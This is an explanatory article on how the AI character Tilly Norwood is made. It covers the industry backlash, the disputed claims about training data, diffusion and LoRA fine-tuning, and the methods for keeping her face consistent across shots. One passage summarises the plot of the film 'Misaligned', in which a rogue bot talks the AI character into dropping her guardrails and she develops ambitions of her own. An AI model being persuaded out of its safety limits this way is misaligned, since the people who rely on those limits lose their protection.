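# How Particle6's AI actress Tilly Norwood is generated and trained

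## Who Tilly Norwood is and what was reported in July 2026

Tilly Norwood is a fictional performer whom Particle6, a London production company, makes with generative AI, which is software that produces new pictures, video, sound or text on request. She looks like a young woman with tousled curls, and her makers write her backstory. She has an Instagram account, a website where visitors can chat with her, a music video and a short list of screen credits. In July 2026, Particle6 announced that she would play the lead in a feature film.

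People disagree about what to call her. News reports mostly use "she" and "AI actress". Sean Astin, president of the American performers' union SAG-AFTRA, said in an interview for CBS News' *There's a new face in Hollywood, generated by AI* that "avatar" and "character" seemed fair labels but "actress" did not. The philosopher Brian Ball argued similarly in Northeastern Global News' *Love it or loathe it, the movie ‘Misaligned’ is provoking debate* (2026) that actors are people and she is not a person. The word "actress" also suggests a single AI that takes direction and performs, but in practice a team of people uses a collection of tools and puts her name to the result.

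Tilly Norwood's creator, Particle6 chief executive Eline van der Velden, was a performer before she founded the company in 2015. Rick on Theater (2026), a theatre blog, describes her as a Curaçao-born Dutch comedian, writer, actress and producer. The Spectator's *The free market can’t stop AI actress Tilly Norwood* says she moved to Britain at 14 to study drama and musical theatre. In 2012 she invented Miss Holland, a character who parodied beauty standards, whom she later played in a comedy series for BBC Three.

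Tilly belongs to a newer part of the business, an AI talent studio called Xicoia. Broadcast, a British television trade magazine, reported that Xicoia would be a separate entity from Particle6 and would create and manage "digital stars" and earn money from them in films, podcasts, advertising and video games. Xicoia planned around 40 of them. It also said it was working with several Hollywood actors who wanted to appear on screen as their younger or current selves, and with the estates of dead performers.

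Van der Velden's explanation of why she made Tilly has changed. In July 2025 she told a trade publication, "We want Tilly to be the next Scarlett Johansson or Natalie Portman", a quote CBS News later put to her. At Xicoia's launch that September, Broadcast reported, she promised "stars that never tire, never age, and can interact with fans". After the outcry that followed, she told CBS late in 2025 that she had only been trying to educate the industry about what was possible, and that Tilly was meant to stay in "her own AI genre" and not take traditional acting jobs. On Tilly's website, Particle6, writing in the character's voice, now describes her as "an awareness project" and "a warning light with a good haircut". The site also sells Tilly and Anti-Tilly hats for £18 each.

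The later explanation could still be sincere. Van der Velden told CBS in the same interview that she had created Tilly to become a global superstar, and a stunt can both educate and make money. But she gave the commercial reason first, along with a business plan, before the backlash began.

Critics mostly see a plan to do without actors. In the CBS interview, Astin imitated the producer's pitch as he hears it: AI is cheaper and easier, and "we don't want to hire you as an actor". Particle6 gave him some grounds for this in 2025, when it claimed that using Tilly could cut production costs by 90 per cent. The Spectator's critic suggested a more personal motive, calling Tilly "fairly clearly her idealized self" and "a digital Frankenstein's monster of video software and ChatGPT". Van der Velden disputes the charge about jobs. In CBS News' *Tilly Norwood's creator insists the AI actor is creating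 Hollywood jobs*, from 23 July 2026, she said that her small team had grown sixfold since she turned to AI, and that the new hires included actors. Hiring at one studio is little evidence of how many actors other producers would hire if the technology worked well.

### From a comedy sketch to a feature film

The main events, in order:

- **First half of 2025.** Xicoia started up in February, and the team settled on Tilly's face and name.
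- **30 July 2025.** Particle6 released "AI Commissioner", a comedy sketch with Tilly among a cast of AI-generated characters and a script by ChatGPT. Reviewers panned it.
- **27 September 2025.** Van der Velden presented Xicoia and Tilly at an industry meeting during the Zurich Film Festival and said that several talent agencies were considering representing her. The trade site Deadline put the agents in its headline. Within days Emily Blunt had called the idea frightening, Melissa Barrera and Natasha Lyonne had urged actors to shun any agency that signed her, and two large agencies, Gersh and WME, had said that they would not. SAG-AFTRA, which according to Fortune (2025) represents about 160,000 people, declared on 30 September that she was "not an actor".
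- **10 March 2026.** Tilly's accounts published "Take the Lead", a music video about the backlash. Good Morning America's *AI-generated 'actress' appears in new music video addressing public backlash* (2026) quoted its lyrics, among them "I'm just a tool, but I've got life".
- **31 May 2026.** Brodesser-Akner (2026), in *Scene Stealer*, profiled Tilly for the New York Times Magazine, having interviewed her through a laptop at a London club with van der Velden in the next seat. Many readers were furious that the magazine had given her the space, as Landymore reported for the technology site Futurism.
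- **6 July 2026.** Particle6 announced the feature film, *Misaligned*.

Stein (2026) gives the last date in *AI-Generated Tilly Norwood to Make History in Feature Film Debut ‘Misaligned’*, written that day. Northeastern Global News dates the announcement a day earlier.

*Misaligned* is a comedy-drama about Tilly, an AI character who lives in the "Tillyverse", a surreal digital world in the cloud. She has no body, childhood or experience of her own, only access to everyone else's. A seductive rogue bot from the dark web talks her into dropping her guardrails, the limits developers place on an AI system's behaviour, and she begins to develop desires and ambitions. She grows more famous as she becomes more human. According to the summary Considine (2026) reported in *Particle6 announces feature starring AI character*, for the trade magazine Televisual, she also develops shame "that her being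 has been built on the whole of humanity". The title comes from AI research, where a misaligned system is one whose aims differ from what people intended.

That shame is very close to the accusation actors make against the studio, but it is a plot point in a comedy and does not reveal which pictures or films went into any of the tools.

Particle6 calls the production a hybrid because film and television professionals will work beside AI specialists. The studio first spent months making test scenes to find out whether current tools could carry emotional, scripted drama with Tilly as the lead. Considine quoted Van der Velden as concluding that they can, "but only with substantial amounts of human craft, skill, judgement and time". In *AI actor Tilly Norwood set for debut amid controversy*, written for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Pierrepont (2026) reported that Van der Velden wants the film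 to prove AI can be more than a cheap replacement for people, an aim that contrasts with the 90 per cent saving.

In July 2026 the feature film *Misaligned* was in early development, and the studio was still signing up its main collaborators. Michelle Waldron, a publicist for Particle6, told Northeastern Global News that production should take about a year, and gave no release date. On 24 September 2026 Tilly's website still listed the film as in development, next to a short film called *Architectrix*. Going by Waldron's estimate, the feature is almost certainly unfinished in December 2026, so nobody outside the studio can yet check claims about how it is made against the finished film.

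### Generative models, prompts and diffusion

A generative model is a program that can produce new pictures, sounds or sentences. Developers train it by showing it a very large number of existing examples and, after each batch, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that its output becomes a little more like the examples. Technology companies such as Google and OpenAI train large general models, called base models, in this way and sell access to many customers.

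A prompt is an instruction that a customer gives the finished model. It guides the model's output but does not change its weights.

Many image apps pass the user's prompt, such as "a hedgehog in a party hat, watercolour", to a diffusion model, which starts from a rectangle of random coloured speckle. In training, the developers added varying amounts of speckle to real pictures and adjusted the model until it could estimate what they had added. To generate an image, the model makes the same kind of estimate on the random speckle, though there is no picture underneath, and the prompt steers the estimate towards hedgehogs and hats. The program removes a little of the estimated speckle and repeats the process some dozens of times until the picture is finished. A video model does this to a run of frames together, so that the hat stays in place from one frame to the next as the head turns.

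If the person types the same words again, the app will normally start from different speckle and produce a different hedgehog. This hardly matters for a birthday card, but it is a serious problem for a performer who must have the same face in every shot of a feature film. Lottie Webb, a producer at Particle6, told Northeastern Global News that continuity was the challenge.

To make pictures for the *Scene Stealer* profile, the New York Times Magazine worked with Particle6 and repeatedly prompted ChatGPT for an image of a young woman. Brodesser-Akner's article included a note with a sample of the detailed wording: "Full body in frame, three‑quarter rear view; legs crossed at the ankle".

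### The two July articles

In the week of the film's announcement, two publications tried to explain the technology behind Tilly to general readers. The first was *I dug into how AI actress Tilly Norwood was trained*, by Amanda Caswell, the AI editor of the consumer technology site Tom's Guide. Caswell wrote that she "immediately hit a wall of proprietary secrets" and that the studio refuses to release the dataset it used to train Tilly. She reported the union's charge that the program behind Tilly was trained on professional performers' work without permission or payment. Critics find the charge plausible, she explained, because video models need enormous amounts of footage to reproduce human movement, lighting and small facial expressions, and much of the world's footage of people expressing themselves shows actors.

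Caswell also reported the company's account, in which a crew of more than 30 uses generative tools to set Tilly's appearance. Directors then work on how she moves through repeated prompting and editing, often combining footage of real people or places with AI-reconstructed material. Van der Velden said that "teaching" the AI to act took over 2,000 iterations, each a round of prompting, looking at the result and prompting again. In the earlier CBS interview, however, the 2,000 iterations went into creating Tilly, and the acting lessons came afterwards.

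Nearly all of this comes from earlier public statements by the union, the actors and van der Velden. Caswell cites no engineer or internal document, so her article is a fair guide to what each side claims but weak evidence about the technology. She also miscounts the crew, describing 30-odd traditional film and television creatives who work with AI specialists. Considine reported that the team of more than 30 already includes the technologists. Caswell's headline, that the truth about Tilly's training "explains the Hollywood backlash", overstates what her article shows. She established only that the company will not name a dataset and that the union believes the worst about the training data.

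The second article, IBM's *AI actor Tilly Norwood is getting a feature film* (2026), appeared in the company's newsletter on 10 July. In it, Antonia Davison asked what it would take to build a whole film around an AI character. Davison wrote that Particle6 had not disclosed its tools for *Misaligned*, so she drew on earlier productions. The 2025 sketch had reportedly used ten pieces of AI software, and the New York Times profile suggested that several systems produce Tilly. Davison expected the film to mix fully generated scenes with performance capture, in which a person acts on camera and software transfers the movement and expression to Tilly. Another set of systems runs the Tilly who answers questions at live events. The article describes the trick as "creating the illusion that there's only one Tilly", which a feature has to maintain for 90 minutes or more.

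IBM sells AI, and the page around the article advertises its AI platform and consulting services. This is a reason to be cautious about Davison's list of what such a film will need, which includes a reliable record of which model generated which shot, because managing many AI systems is the kind of work IBM offers to do. It is a weaker reason to doubt the account of several systems, which Davison took from the profile and presented as a suggestion. The forecast about performance capture is her own, and she hedged it with "likely".

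Webb told Northeastern Global News that the team uses "a mix of off-the-shelf, publicly available AI tools", which she did not name, together with its own workflows, and that "every frame is generated rather than captured once on a set". In the same article, Jason Donati, an animator at Northeastern University, made the stronger claim that the result involved no motion capture and no voice actor. But Donati was commenting from outside the production, and Webb's description does not rule out Davison's guess, because a model can generate every frame and still follow an actor's recorded movements. Her remark about the tools also casts doubt on the idea of a secret dataset for Tilly. If the studio uses publicly available models, the companies that built them chose most of the training data, and Particle6 may not have a list to release.

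## What "trained" means when it is said of Tilly Norwood

SAG-AFTRA's statement, as quoted by Northeastern Global News, said that the computer program behind Tilly "was trained on the work of countless professional performers". Others describe the character herself as trained. *Would you watch a film with an AI actor?*, an article on the University of Melbourne's website, states that Norwood "has been trained on the performances of hundreds of actors", and Tom's Guide mentioned a specific dataset that Particle6 used to train her.

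Reports about Tilly use "training" and "teaching" loosely for at least four activities. Only base-model training and fine-tuning change a model's weights.

| Activity | Who does it | What data it needs | Do weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a base model | A technology company such as Google or OpenAI | Enormous collections of pictures, video, sound or text | Yes, all of them |
| Fine-tuning on one character | Anyone with access to a model's weights, or a company selling the service | A few pictures of the character, or a few dozen | Yes, or a small added set |
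| Prompting repeatedly and keeping the best result | Any customer | None, apart from the prompt and perhaps a reference image | No |
| Writing a chatbot's standing instructions | Whoever runs the character | A written description of the personality | No |

Van der Velden has given a fair lay account of how companies train base models. She told the trade magazine TVBEurope that the network behind an image tool learns "how a female face is shaped" from billions of pieces of data (Priestley, *Tilly is my Mickey Mouse*). Particle6 takes no part in that training.

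Fine-tuning trains a finished model a little further on a small set of examples, such as one character's face from many angles. Hobbyists often use a shortcut called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. The weights are stored in large tables of numbers. For a table W, LoRA trains two thin tables, B and A, and the model then computes with W + sBA, where s sets the strength of the correction BA. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. At a rank of 32, meaning that the short side of each thin table is 32 numbers long, B and A together hold only 64,000.

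Training a LoRA also takes few pictures. On Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, the description of *Freya Lindgren*, a LoRA for a single character, lists 25 captioned images and a rank of 32. Users load the LoRA and put the character's name in a prompt to reproduce her appearance.

AI studios work by prompting repeatedly and keeping the best result. The studio Genre.ai generated 300 to 400 clips to get the 15 it wanted for an advertisement for the prediction market Kalshi, according to *AI Video Goes Mainstream*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI. The studio made 20 to 27 clips for each one it kept, and rejecting the others did not train the model.

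Standing instructions matter for the Tilly who answers questions on a screen. Companies usually give a chatbot a personality by writing a text about who it is, how it talks and what it should refuse to discuss. The software places this text ahead of every conversation, where the user can't see it. Priestley reported that Van der Velden compared developing Tilly's "brain" to raising a child from newborn to 18 in a couple of months, and said the team had to craft her personality and how she responds. Oliver Webb, in *IBC keynote Eline van der Velden on creating AI actor Tilly Norwood*, quoted her on the company's "head of character" and on staff who "prompt and decide on characters and personality" for clients' brand ambassadors. If Tilly's personality comes only from instructions, the comparison with a child fails, because deleting the text would immediately return the model to its default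 manner.

### The 2,000 iterations

Most accounts of how Tilly was made mention the number 2,000, which seems to come from van der Velden each time. She puts it most plainly in The Ankler's *A Fascinating, Unsettling Conversation with Tilly Norwood's Creator*, the transcript of an onstage interview in Lisbon: "we went through about 2,000 photos in order to find the right Tilly". Priestley reports almost 2,000 iterations "to get Tilly right", which van der Velden attributed to AI tools being less consistent at the time. Brodesser-Akner reports about 2,000 tries, and the New York Times Magazine printed some of the rejected faces. Primetimer quoted van der Velden as saying that many versions were "too beautiful" or lacked a girl-next-door quality.

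These accounts are all about Tilly's appearance. They agree with van der Velden's late-2025 CBS News interview, in which she showed the reporter some of the acting tests that followed and called the acting "not up to my standards at all".

News coverage muddled the story in July 2026. On the day Particle6 announced the film, CBS News' *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film* linked to the earlier interview but wrote of "some 2,000 iterations of the AI tool", followed by gradual lessons in acting. That wording could suggest 2,000 versions of a piece of software, each better at acting than the last. Tom's Guide that week described the 2,000 iterations as the acting lessons themselves, without saying where van der Velden had said so. Unless a separate statement turns up, the figure refers to the search for a face, and it is a mistake to say that teaching the AI to act took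 2,000 iterations.

Nobody has published a count for the acting, but Broadcast International's *Particle 6 wants AI creation Tilly Norwood*, from July 2025, describes the work on the first sketch. One line was a question about whether Tilly could cry on Graham Norton's talk show, and the software stressed the wrong word. Van der Velden wanted the voice to sound more doubtful, so she looked for words to describe the emotion. "It's like instructing an actor really," she said. The comparison holds only for a single line. An actor can apply a note in the next scene, whereas the model starts the next clip with the same weights as before, so someone has to supply the note again.

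By the spring of 2026, van der Velden was also doing some of the acting. TheWrap reported that she played Tilly in the "Take the Lead" video through motion capture. If Tilly's performances have improved since the first tests, the most likely causes are newer base models and the use of a trained actor for motion capture, although better prompting probably helped too.

### How much of a face comes from choosing it

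A rough calculation illustrates how much 2,000 attempts could contribute to a face, but it does not measure anything Particle6 did.

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Eleven such answers can single out one item among 2,048 (2¹¹), so picking one image out of 2,000 supplies at most about 11 bits. An uncompressed colour image 1,024 pixels square takes up about 25 million bits, and commonly a million or more even after compression.

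The prompts add to the 11 bits. A 100-character prompt, stored as plain text, takes up 800 bits. The team also changed course in response to results as they came in, which is more than a single choice at the end, but even a separate yes or no on each of 2,000 images would come to only 2,000 bits.

Some of the remaining detail comes by chance from the random speckle, but the model can turn speckle into a face with pores and a plausible dimple only because of what it learned in training. The arithmetic supports the union on this point. Van der Velden's team spent months steering and selecting, but however good their judgement was, they did not supply the knowledge of what people look like.

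Bits are a poor measure of artistic contribution, though. A casting director who picks one actor from 2,000 also supplies about 11 bits, and the film may depend on that choice. This kind of calculation also can't show whose pictures the model was trained on, or whether Tilly resembles any of those people.

### A documented case of training a model on a character

Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, has described how it trained models on one character, Ada, a young woman kept awake by noisy neighbours in the animated short *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*. The director, Connie He, drew the storyboards, and the production designer, Yingzong Xin, created Ada and painted her world. According to Google's *How animators and AI researchers made 'Dear Upstairs Neighbors'*, researchers built tools that let the artists fine-tune their own versions of Imagen, an image model, and Veo, a video model, on this artwork,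 and a few example images were enough to teach the models a new visual concept.

Xin's design for Ada's hair, for example, has a poof and a messy bun that must always show in her outline and never hide her face. This works in flat drawings, but a solid 3D model of the hair looks wrong from some angles. After fine-tuning on images of Ada, Veo adjusted the hair's shapes as her head turned, so the outline stayed correct. The researchers were surprised that it had learned two-point perspective from the concept art, as well as the colours and textures.

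Fine-tuning Veo reproduced Ada's appearance but not her acting. When the team gave the fine-tuned model only a written prompt, it produced movement that Google called "random, uncontrolled, and often bizarre". So animators made rough versions of the shots in ordinary animation software, with the timing and expressions they wanted, and the models converted these into the painted style. Even then, no final shot came from a single generation. The team critiqued each shot in daily reviews and built tools to redo part of a frame without losing the rest. Google was promoting its own products, so its praise for the results warrants some scepticism, but it had little reason to invent the problems with movement.

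Xin and her colleagues made the fine-tuning pictures for the film. But Veo and Imagen had already been trained as base models on other data before they were fine-tuned on Ada, so an artist's consent to the fine-tuning does not establish anything about that earlier training.

Google's researchers could also access the weights of Veo and Imagen because Google owns both models. A studio that pays to use Veo doesn't have that access. It could still buy fine-tuning from a company that offers it, or download a model with freely available weights and fine-tune it itself.

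### Whether Particle6 has a Tilly dataset to withhold

Priestley reported that van der Velden's team made Tilly with publicly available tools, and that van der Velden stressed that Tilly "has not been trained on any proprietary data". "Proprietary" is ambiguous here. If it means owned by anyone, the claim can hardly be true of the base models, and van der Velden does not seem to think it is. She told The Ankler that models train on vast amounts of data, which she agreed should be "properly licensed and paid for", and that she hoped the court cases about it would be settled. The article's introduction says that van der Velden "works only with licensed material". That could describe what she puts into the tools, since she said her team keeps copyrighted material out of its prompts, but it does not fit what she said about the tools' training data.

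She more likely meant that Particle6 had added no dataset of its own. If so, there was no Tilly dataset when the studio chose Tilly's face, and Tom's Guide was criticizing the studio for withholding something it did not have. The prompts and rejected pictures exist, or once did, but they are a record of the studio using a model, not training data.

Particle6 may have fine-tuned a model on her since then, but it does not appear to have publicly confirmed or denied this. The software list that Broadcast International printed with the 2025 sketch gives Runway and Flux, two AI image tools, for "Character variations/copies" and has no entry for fine-tuning. That does not rule out fine-tuning, because some versions of Flux are free to download and people often fine-tune them.

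The company's job advertisements mostly suggest that it uses other firms' models. Particle6's *Graduate Position*, for an AI engineer, lists "Prompt Engineering & Model Tuning" as a duty, but the description covers designing prompts and testing outputs. Particle6's *Full Stack Engineer* involves connecting outside AI platforms to the studio's character pipelines and working with custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with saved instructions. Xicoia's *Head of AI Development* includes overseeing new AI tools for digital avatars but doesn't mention training models. In August 2026, Xicoia's *Product Manager* (2026) listed managing outside partners for conversation, voice and avatars among the duties.

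One advertisement, for a video editor, leaves more room for doubt. Particle6 asked for experience with several AI tools, including ComfyUI, a program for linking image and video models into a sequence of steps. ComfyUI can run fine-tuned models, and one of the researchers on *Dear Upstairs Neighbors* used it that way, but many people use it to run unmodified models.

The advertisements suggest a company that assembles other people's technology, but they are weak evidence about fine-tuning, which takes so little that a recruiter would not need to mention it. If 25 pictures are enough for a hobbyist, someone at Particle6 could do it with stills from the music video. The studio also has a reason to fine-tune, because it needs continuity. But it could get much of the same benefit by giving a model reference images along with the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Van der Velden told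 Broadcast International in July 2025 that "now with characters you can just take them from photographs". When the New York Times Magazine sent the studio its ChatGPT pictures of a young woman, Particle6 adjusted them to look like Tilly. The magazine's note on the images does not explain how, and either technique could have been used.

Particle6 claims one piece of technology, DeepFame, as its own. At Xicoia's launch, Broadcast described DeepFame as the company's "proprietary avatar personality engine". Tubefilter's *There's now an AI talent studio for "hyperreal digital stars"* (2025) credited it with Tilly's likeness as well as her personality, which is hard to reconcile with van der Velden's account of publicly available tools. Neither article gives technical detail. DeepFame may be a model the company trained, or code that joins other companies' models to a file of character notes. A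 business could truthfully call either one proprietary.

If a fine-tuning set exists, it probably consists of pictures of Tilly, most of them made by other AI models, and perhaps some footage of van der Velden performing. There is no evidence that the studio added photographs of other performers. Unless it did, actors would learn almost nothing from the set's publication about whether their work was used to train the base models.

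## How her face was made and kept the same

Van der Velden started looking for a face after a conference in London in 2024, where she first saw AI-generated video. She had been using AI to make production work more efficient, but had not known that a short prompt could produce pictures and sound of that quality. According to Brodesser-Akner's profile, she decided that an actress with a name and a face would show this to film and television people.

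In her first request to ChatGPT, Van der Velden introduced herself as its human counterpart and, without describing a face, wrote, "We're going to make the most famous actress together." After some back and forth, she asked for "symmetrical features, clear radiant skin, captivating green eyes" and long hair. The first results were poor, with one looking like anime and another like a character from a fantasy video game. She got a version she liked with "A pretty woman, dark hair, brown eyes, smiling, semitransparent dress", then refined it by asking for a physique that several cultures would see as fit and for pores like those on real skin.

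Most of the generated pictures were unusable. Some were pixelated, others looked airbrushed, and many showed a half-dressed woman on a bed. Some Tillys had three legs, six fingers on one hand, or a second head growing out of the first, and quite a few looked like Kim Kardashian. Van der Velden also rejected faces that suggested any single ethnic background too strongly. In a Hollywood Reporter interview excerpted in Celebitchy's *Creator of AI ‘actor’ Tilly Norwood*, she said Tilly should represent Britain "and the mix that it is". But *Is Tilly Norwood the Most Dangerous “Actress” in Hollywood?* (Bradley, 2026) notes that she has also often called Tilly a classic "English rose", a phrase that usually means a fair-skinned beauty.

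The prompts themselves probably caused some of these failures. Symmetrical features and clear radiant skin describe an airbrushed face, and asking for a semitransparent dress makes a sexualised picture more likely, whatever the training data added. Van der Velden told de Jong (2026), in *Tilly Norwood*, that she had wondered early on whether the character should be half robot, that the first versions were too perfect, and that she wanted visible imperfections. In a talk quoted in Primetimer's *Who is Tilly Norwood?*, she later credited Tilly's fame to her girl-next-door quality.

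The last change van der Velden asked for was freckles. Minutes later, on 6 March 2025, she told her staff that the woman in the picture was called Tilly Norwood. She had also used AI to work on the name, and had rejected Nova Lux, Tilly Warner and a double-barrelled surname.

By then the team had concluded that simple prompts worked best. A plausible technical reason is that each extra phrase makes the picture more like the training images described with such words, and "captivating" is a word from glamour photography. But nobody has published a comparison. The team may also have moved to simple prompts late in the search, when it already had a good picture and only needed to ask for freckles.

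Van der Velden told Bradley that the work took 15 people six months. Counting back from March would put the start in about September 2024. But the six months may include some of the work on Tilly's backstory and personality, which van der Velden has said took months more after the face was finished.

### The first image generator

Nobody has publicly named the program that generated the face. Broadcast's *Particle 6 wants AI creation Tilly Norwood to be the next Scarlett* lists the software for the July 2025 sketch, with Google's Imagen 4 for still pictures of characters and Veo 3 for video. Neither can have produced the original face, because Google announced both on 20 May 2025, almost eleven weeks after the freckles appeared.

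ChatGPT is the obvious candidate, since van der Velden typed her first requests into it. If ChatGPT did make the pictures, it almost certainly used DALL·E 3, the diffusion model that handled its image requests until OpenAI replaced it with GPT-4o's built-in image generator on 25 March 2025. ChatGPT rewrote users' requests before sending them to DALL·E 3, so the image model may not have received the prompts van der Velden remembers.

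The anime and video-game faces would fit DALL·E 3, whose people often looked like illustrations. The half-dressed images fit less well, because OpenAI blocked sexual images. Brodesser-Akner attributes the pictures only to "the A.I." Many people at the time wrote prompts with ChatGPT and pasted them into a separate image generator, and van der Velden's team may have done the same. Flux and Runway, listed for copies and variations of characters, were both available before March 2025. The team may well have used more than one program over 2,000 attempts.

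### From random noise to a face

Whichever generator it was, it was probably a diffusion model, as most image generators were in early 2025. The speckle that developers add to the training pictures is usually called noise, and it follows a simple formula. For each number x in a picture, such as the brightness of one dot, the training software draws a random number n and computes

noisy value = a·x + b·n, where a² + b² = 1.

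When a is close to 1 the picture is almost clean, and when a is close to 0 it is almost pure noise. Suppose x is 0.8, n is −0.5, a is 0.6 and b is 0.8. The noisy value is 0.48 − 0.40 = 0.08. A model that estimates n correctly can reverse the calculation to recover the original brightness, (0.08 + 0.40) ÷ 0.6 = 0.8. To help with the estimate, the training software also gives the model the noise level and usually a caption.

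To make a new face, the program runs the process without an original:

1. It fills a grid with random numbers.
2. A separate network, the text encoder, turns the prompt into lists of numbers that the diffusion model can use.
3. The model estimates the noise in the grid. Subtracting the estimate gives a guess at the finished picture, which at first is a blur, close to an average of all the pictures that would suit the prompt.
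4. The program moves the grid a small way towards that guess, asks for a new estimate, and carries on until little noise is left.

When the program generates a face, the early rounds set the position of the head and the direction of the light. Later rounds shape the jaw and eyes, and the last ones add pores and eyelashes. The model has learned which things usually appear next to each other, but the program doesn't count legs at any stage, so it can draw a convincing leg beside a skirt and then another one on the far side.

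The prompt's influence is adjustable. In many systems the model makes two estimates in each round, one with the prompt (p) and one without it (q), and the program uses

q + g·(p − q).

When g is 1, this is just the estimate made with the prompt. Early open models commonly used a value of about 7, which exaggerates whatever the prompt changed. Pictures then follow the prompt more closely but vary less, and at high settings they take on harsh colours and an artificial polish. That could be another source of the airbrushed pictures of Tilly, though nobody outside the team knows what settings it used or whether its tools let it choose them.

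Van der Velden, who has a physics degree, told Priestley that the trained network "de-noises" the picture and works through more and more pixels to reach a finer grain. She is right about the de-noising, but the number of pixels increases only in systems that make a small picture and then enlarge it. In a basic diffusion model, the grid stays the same size while the detail grows.

In the interview that Celebitchy excerpted, she also said that the user works with text to "position pixels in a probabilistic position on a blank canvas". Chance is involved, but the canvas starts full of noise, and the pixels change colour without moving. Many models do not work on pixels directly. Stable Diffusion, an early open model, compressed a 512-by-512-pixel picture from 786,432 numbers to 16,384, ran the diffusion on those, and converted the result back into pixels.

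These are small slips in a spoken explanation. Her next claim is more important. She said that unless the prompt asks for a particular person, the model is "not pulling that data from the data set". She is right that the program doesn't look anything up, and it doesn't need the training pictures once training is over. But the same is true when a prompt names someone. In both cases the picture comes from the same weights, which the training data shaped, so leaving names out of the prompt doesn't remove the influence of the people in that data. That influence doesn't necessarily make any of them recognisable in the result.

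### Why the same prompt gives a different woman

The random grid in the first step is generated from a number called the seed. With the same model, settings, prompt and seed, the program normally produces the same picture, but most apps change the seed each time. The prompt "A pretty woman, dark hair, brown eyes, smiling" describes millions of women, so which face appears depends on the random grid.

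Fixing the seed helps less than it might seem to. For *An Incredibly Average Face*, an artist's study of how image generators define facial beauty, Hartmann made sets of portraits from a single seed, 264523154666154. The prompts all asked for a portrait of "a incredibly average face" and differed only in the closing words, which set the style. Because the seed keeps the starting noise the same, this is a sensible way to see what a change of wording does.

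A film needs much bigger changes than that. If the prompt has Tilly looking over her shoulder, the dots that would have become her left eye must now become hair. The seed fixes only the noise in each part of the grid. It doesn't contain a description of a woman that the program could show from another angle, so the same seed with a new pose can easily produce a different person.

A longer prompt does not solve the problem either, because words such as "dimples" and "freckles" narrow the choice, but no ordinary description gives the distance between two particular eyes. When van der Velden found the picture she wanted, she had only that one image of the face. She told The Ankler that the team's reaction was "okay, great, now let's recreate her".

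### Holding one face across shots

Giving the model the face itself avoids this problem. The simplest method is to start from the chosen picture instead of pure noise. The program adds enough noise to hide fine detail but not the shape of the face, then runs the last part of the usual process with a new prompt. The result is the same woman with, for instance, different skin. An editor can also mark one area, such as the hair, and have the program regenerate only that.

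Van der Velden told The Hollywood Reporter that her team changed Tilly's skin, freckles and hair and enlarged the pictures, so the final face was probably heavily edited rather than a single lucky result. She hasn't explained how the team made those changes, but standard methods in early 2025 involved adding noise to an image and regenerating it. These methods work better for changing freckles than for turning the head, because a new pose needs so much noise that the face is lost along with the old pose.

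Reference images allow larger changes. In one common design, a network converts the reference picture into lists of numbers, which the diffusion model uses in every round, much as it uses the prompt. Some newer models process small patches of the reference picture alongside patches of the picture they are making, which lets them carry over finer detail. The user can then ask for a picture of the woman in the reference on a beach or in profile. The model still has to invent whatever the reference leaves out, and a photograph taken from the front shows little of the back of her head. A studio can reduce the guessing by approving pictures from several angles and supplying more than one.

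The model does not always follow a reference image, though. In *Building a DnD Dungeon Master out of Claude Part II*, a developer at the technology consultancy Xebia described supplying a clear picture of a man for a male elf in a fantasy game and repeatedly getting a woman. The developer attributed this to the many feminine elves in the model's training images, which outweighed the reference. Adding a line in capitals to the prompt, including "NOT female", fixed it. This is one person's anecdote, but it fits how the method works, since the reference is one of several influences on the estimate. The same thing could happen with Tilly. If a model usually generates young women with smooth skin and even teeth, it will tend to give her those features wherever the reference is weak.

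The usual method for video is image-to-video generation. The studio first makes a still of Tilly in the right costume and setting, then gives it to a video model as the opening frame. Her face tends to stay the same within a clip because the model generates the frames together. Particle6 used tools of this kind for the 2025 sketch.

Keeping her face the same from one shot to the next is harder. When Veo 3 launched, it made eight-second clips, so a 90-minute film would need at least 675 of them. If the studio starts each clip from the last frame of the one before, small errors build up. Using the same approved stills for every shot avoids this, but then the light, the costume and the room have to match as well. In July 2025, van der Velden told Broadcast that consistency had been a problem only a few months earlier, "especially with environments".

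Particle6 doesn't need its own model for any of this. Van der Velden told Priestley that anyone could upload a picture of Tilly to Veo 3 and use it as a reference, although she added that the image is copyrighted. A stranger with a few good stills could therefore make a passable Tilly, so the studio's control over her face depends more on the law and its own skill than on secret technology.

Fine-tuning a model on pictures of Tilly would keep her face more consistent. When Van der Velden told de Jong "we are still fine-tuning her", she most likely meant ordinary tinkering rather than training a model. She was describing how the team had made Tilly look more human, and the quote comes from the English version of a Dutch magazine's interview.

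A file name gives a small clue to how the studio worked on its pictures in 2026. On Tilly's website, Particle6 illustrates the planned short film *Architectrix* with a still whose file name includes "openart-gpt-image-2-edit" and "gigapixel". OpenArt is a site that offers many companies' image models, GPT Image 2 is an OpenAI model, and Gigapixel is a program for enlarging and sharpening pictures. The name also includes a 13-digit number that, read as a computer timestamp, gives 1 June 2026. So someone probably edited an existing picture with OpenAI's model that day and then sharpened it. File names can mislead, and this one covers a single publicity still. But it is consistent with the studio using other companies' tools, and it is a reason not to assume that every current image of Tilly was made by diffusion. OpenAI has said that its GPT-4o image generator, released in March 2025, builds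 up a picture piece by piece, whereas diffusion removes noise from the whole picture at once.

Researchers usually measure how well a method keeps a face with software built for face recognition. It turns each face into a list of numbers, often 512 of them, and compares two lists, u and v, by the angle between them:

similarity = (u · v) ÷ (|u| |v|).

A score of 1 means that the lists point in exactly the same direction, and unrelated faces score near 0. Particle6 does not appear to have published any such scores for Tilly. The scores would not reflect some of what a viewer notices, because developers train face-recognition software to ignore make-up, lighting and other things that vary between photographs of the same person.

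The best public evidence is therefore what people have seen. In April 2026, more than a year after van der Velden settled on the face, Bradley wrote that Tilly could pass for human at a glance, but that her freckles came and went between pictures and her teeth changed shape. A recognition score could easily fail to reflect these changes, but a make-up artist or continuity supervisor on an ordinary film would be expected to catch them. Bradley was looking at publicity pictures, which the studio could choose and retouch one at a time, whereas in a feature film the freckles have to match from shot to shot.

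## How her scenes are acted

Particle6 produces Tilly's scripted performances either in generative mode, where a video model creates her movements and expressions from a written prompt, or through performance capture of a human actor.

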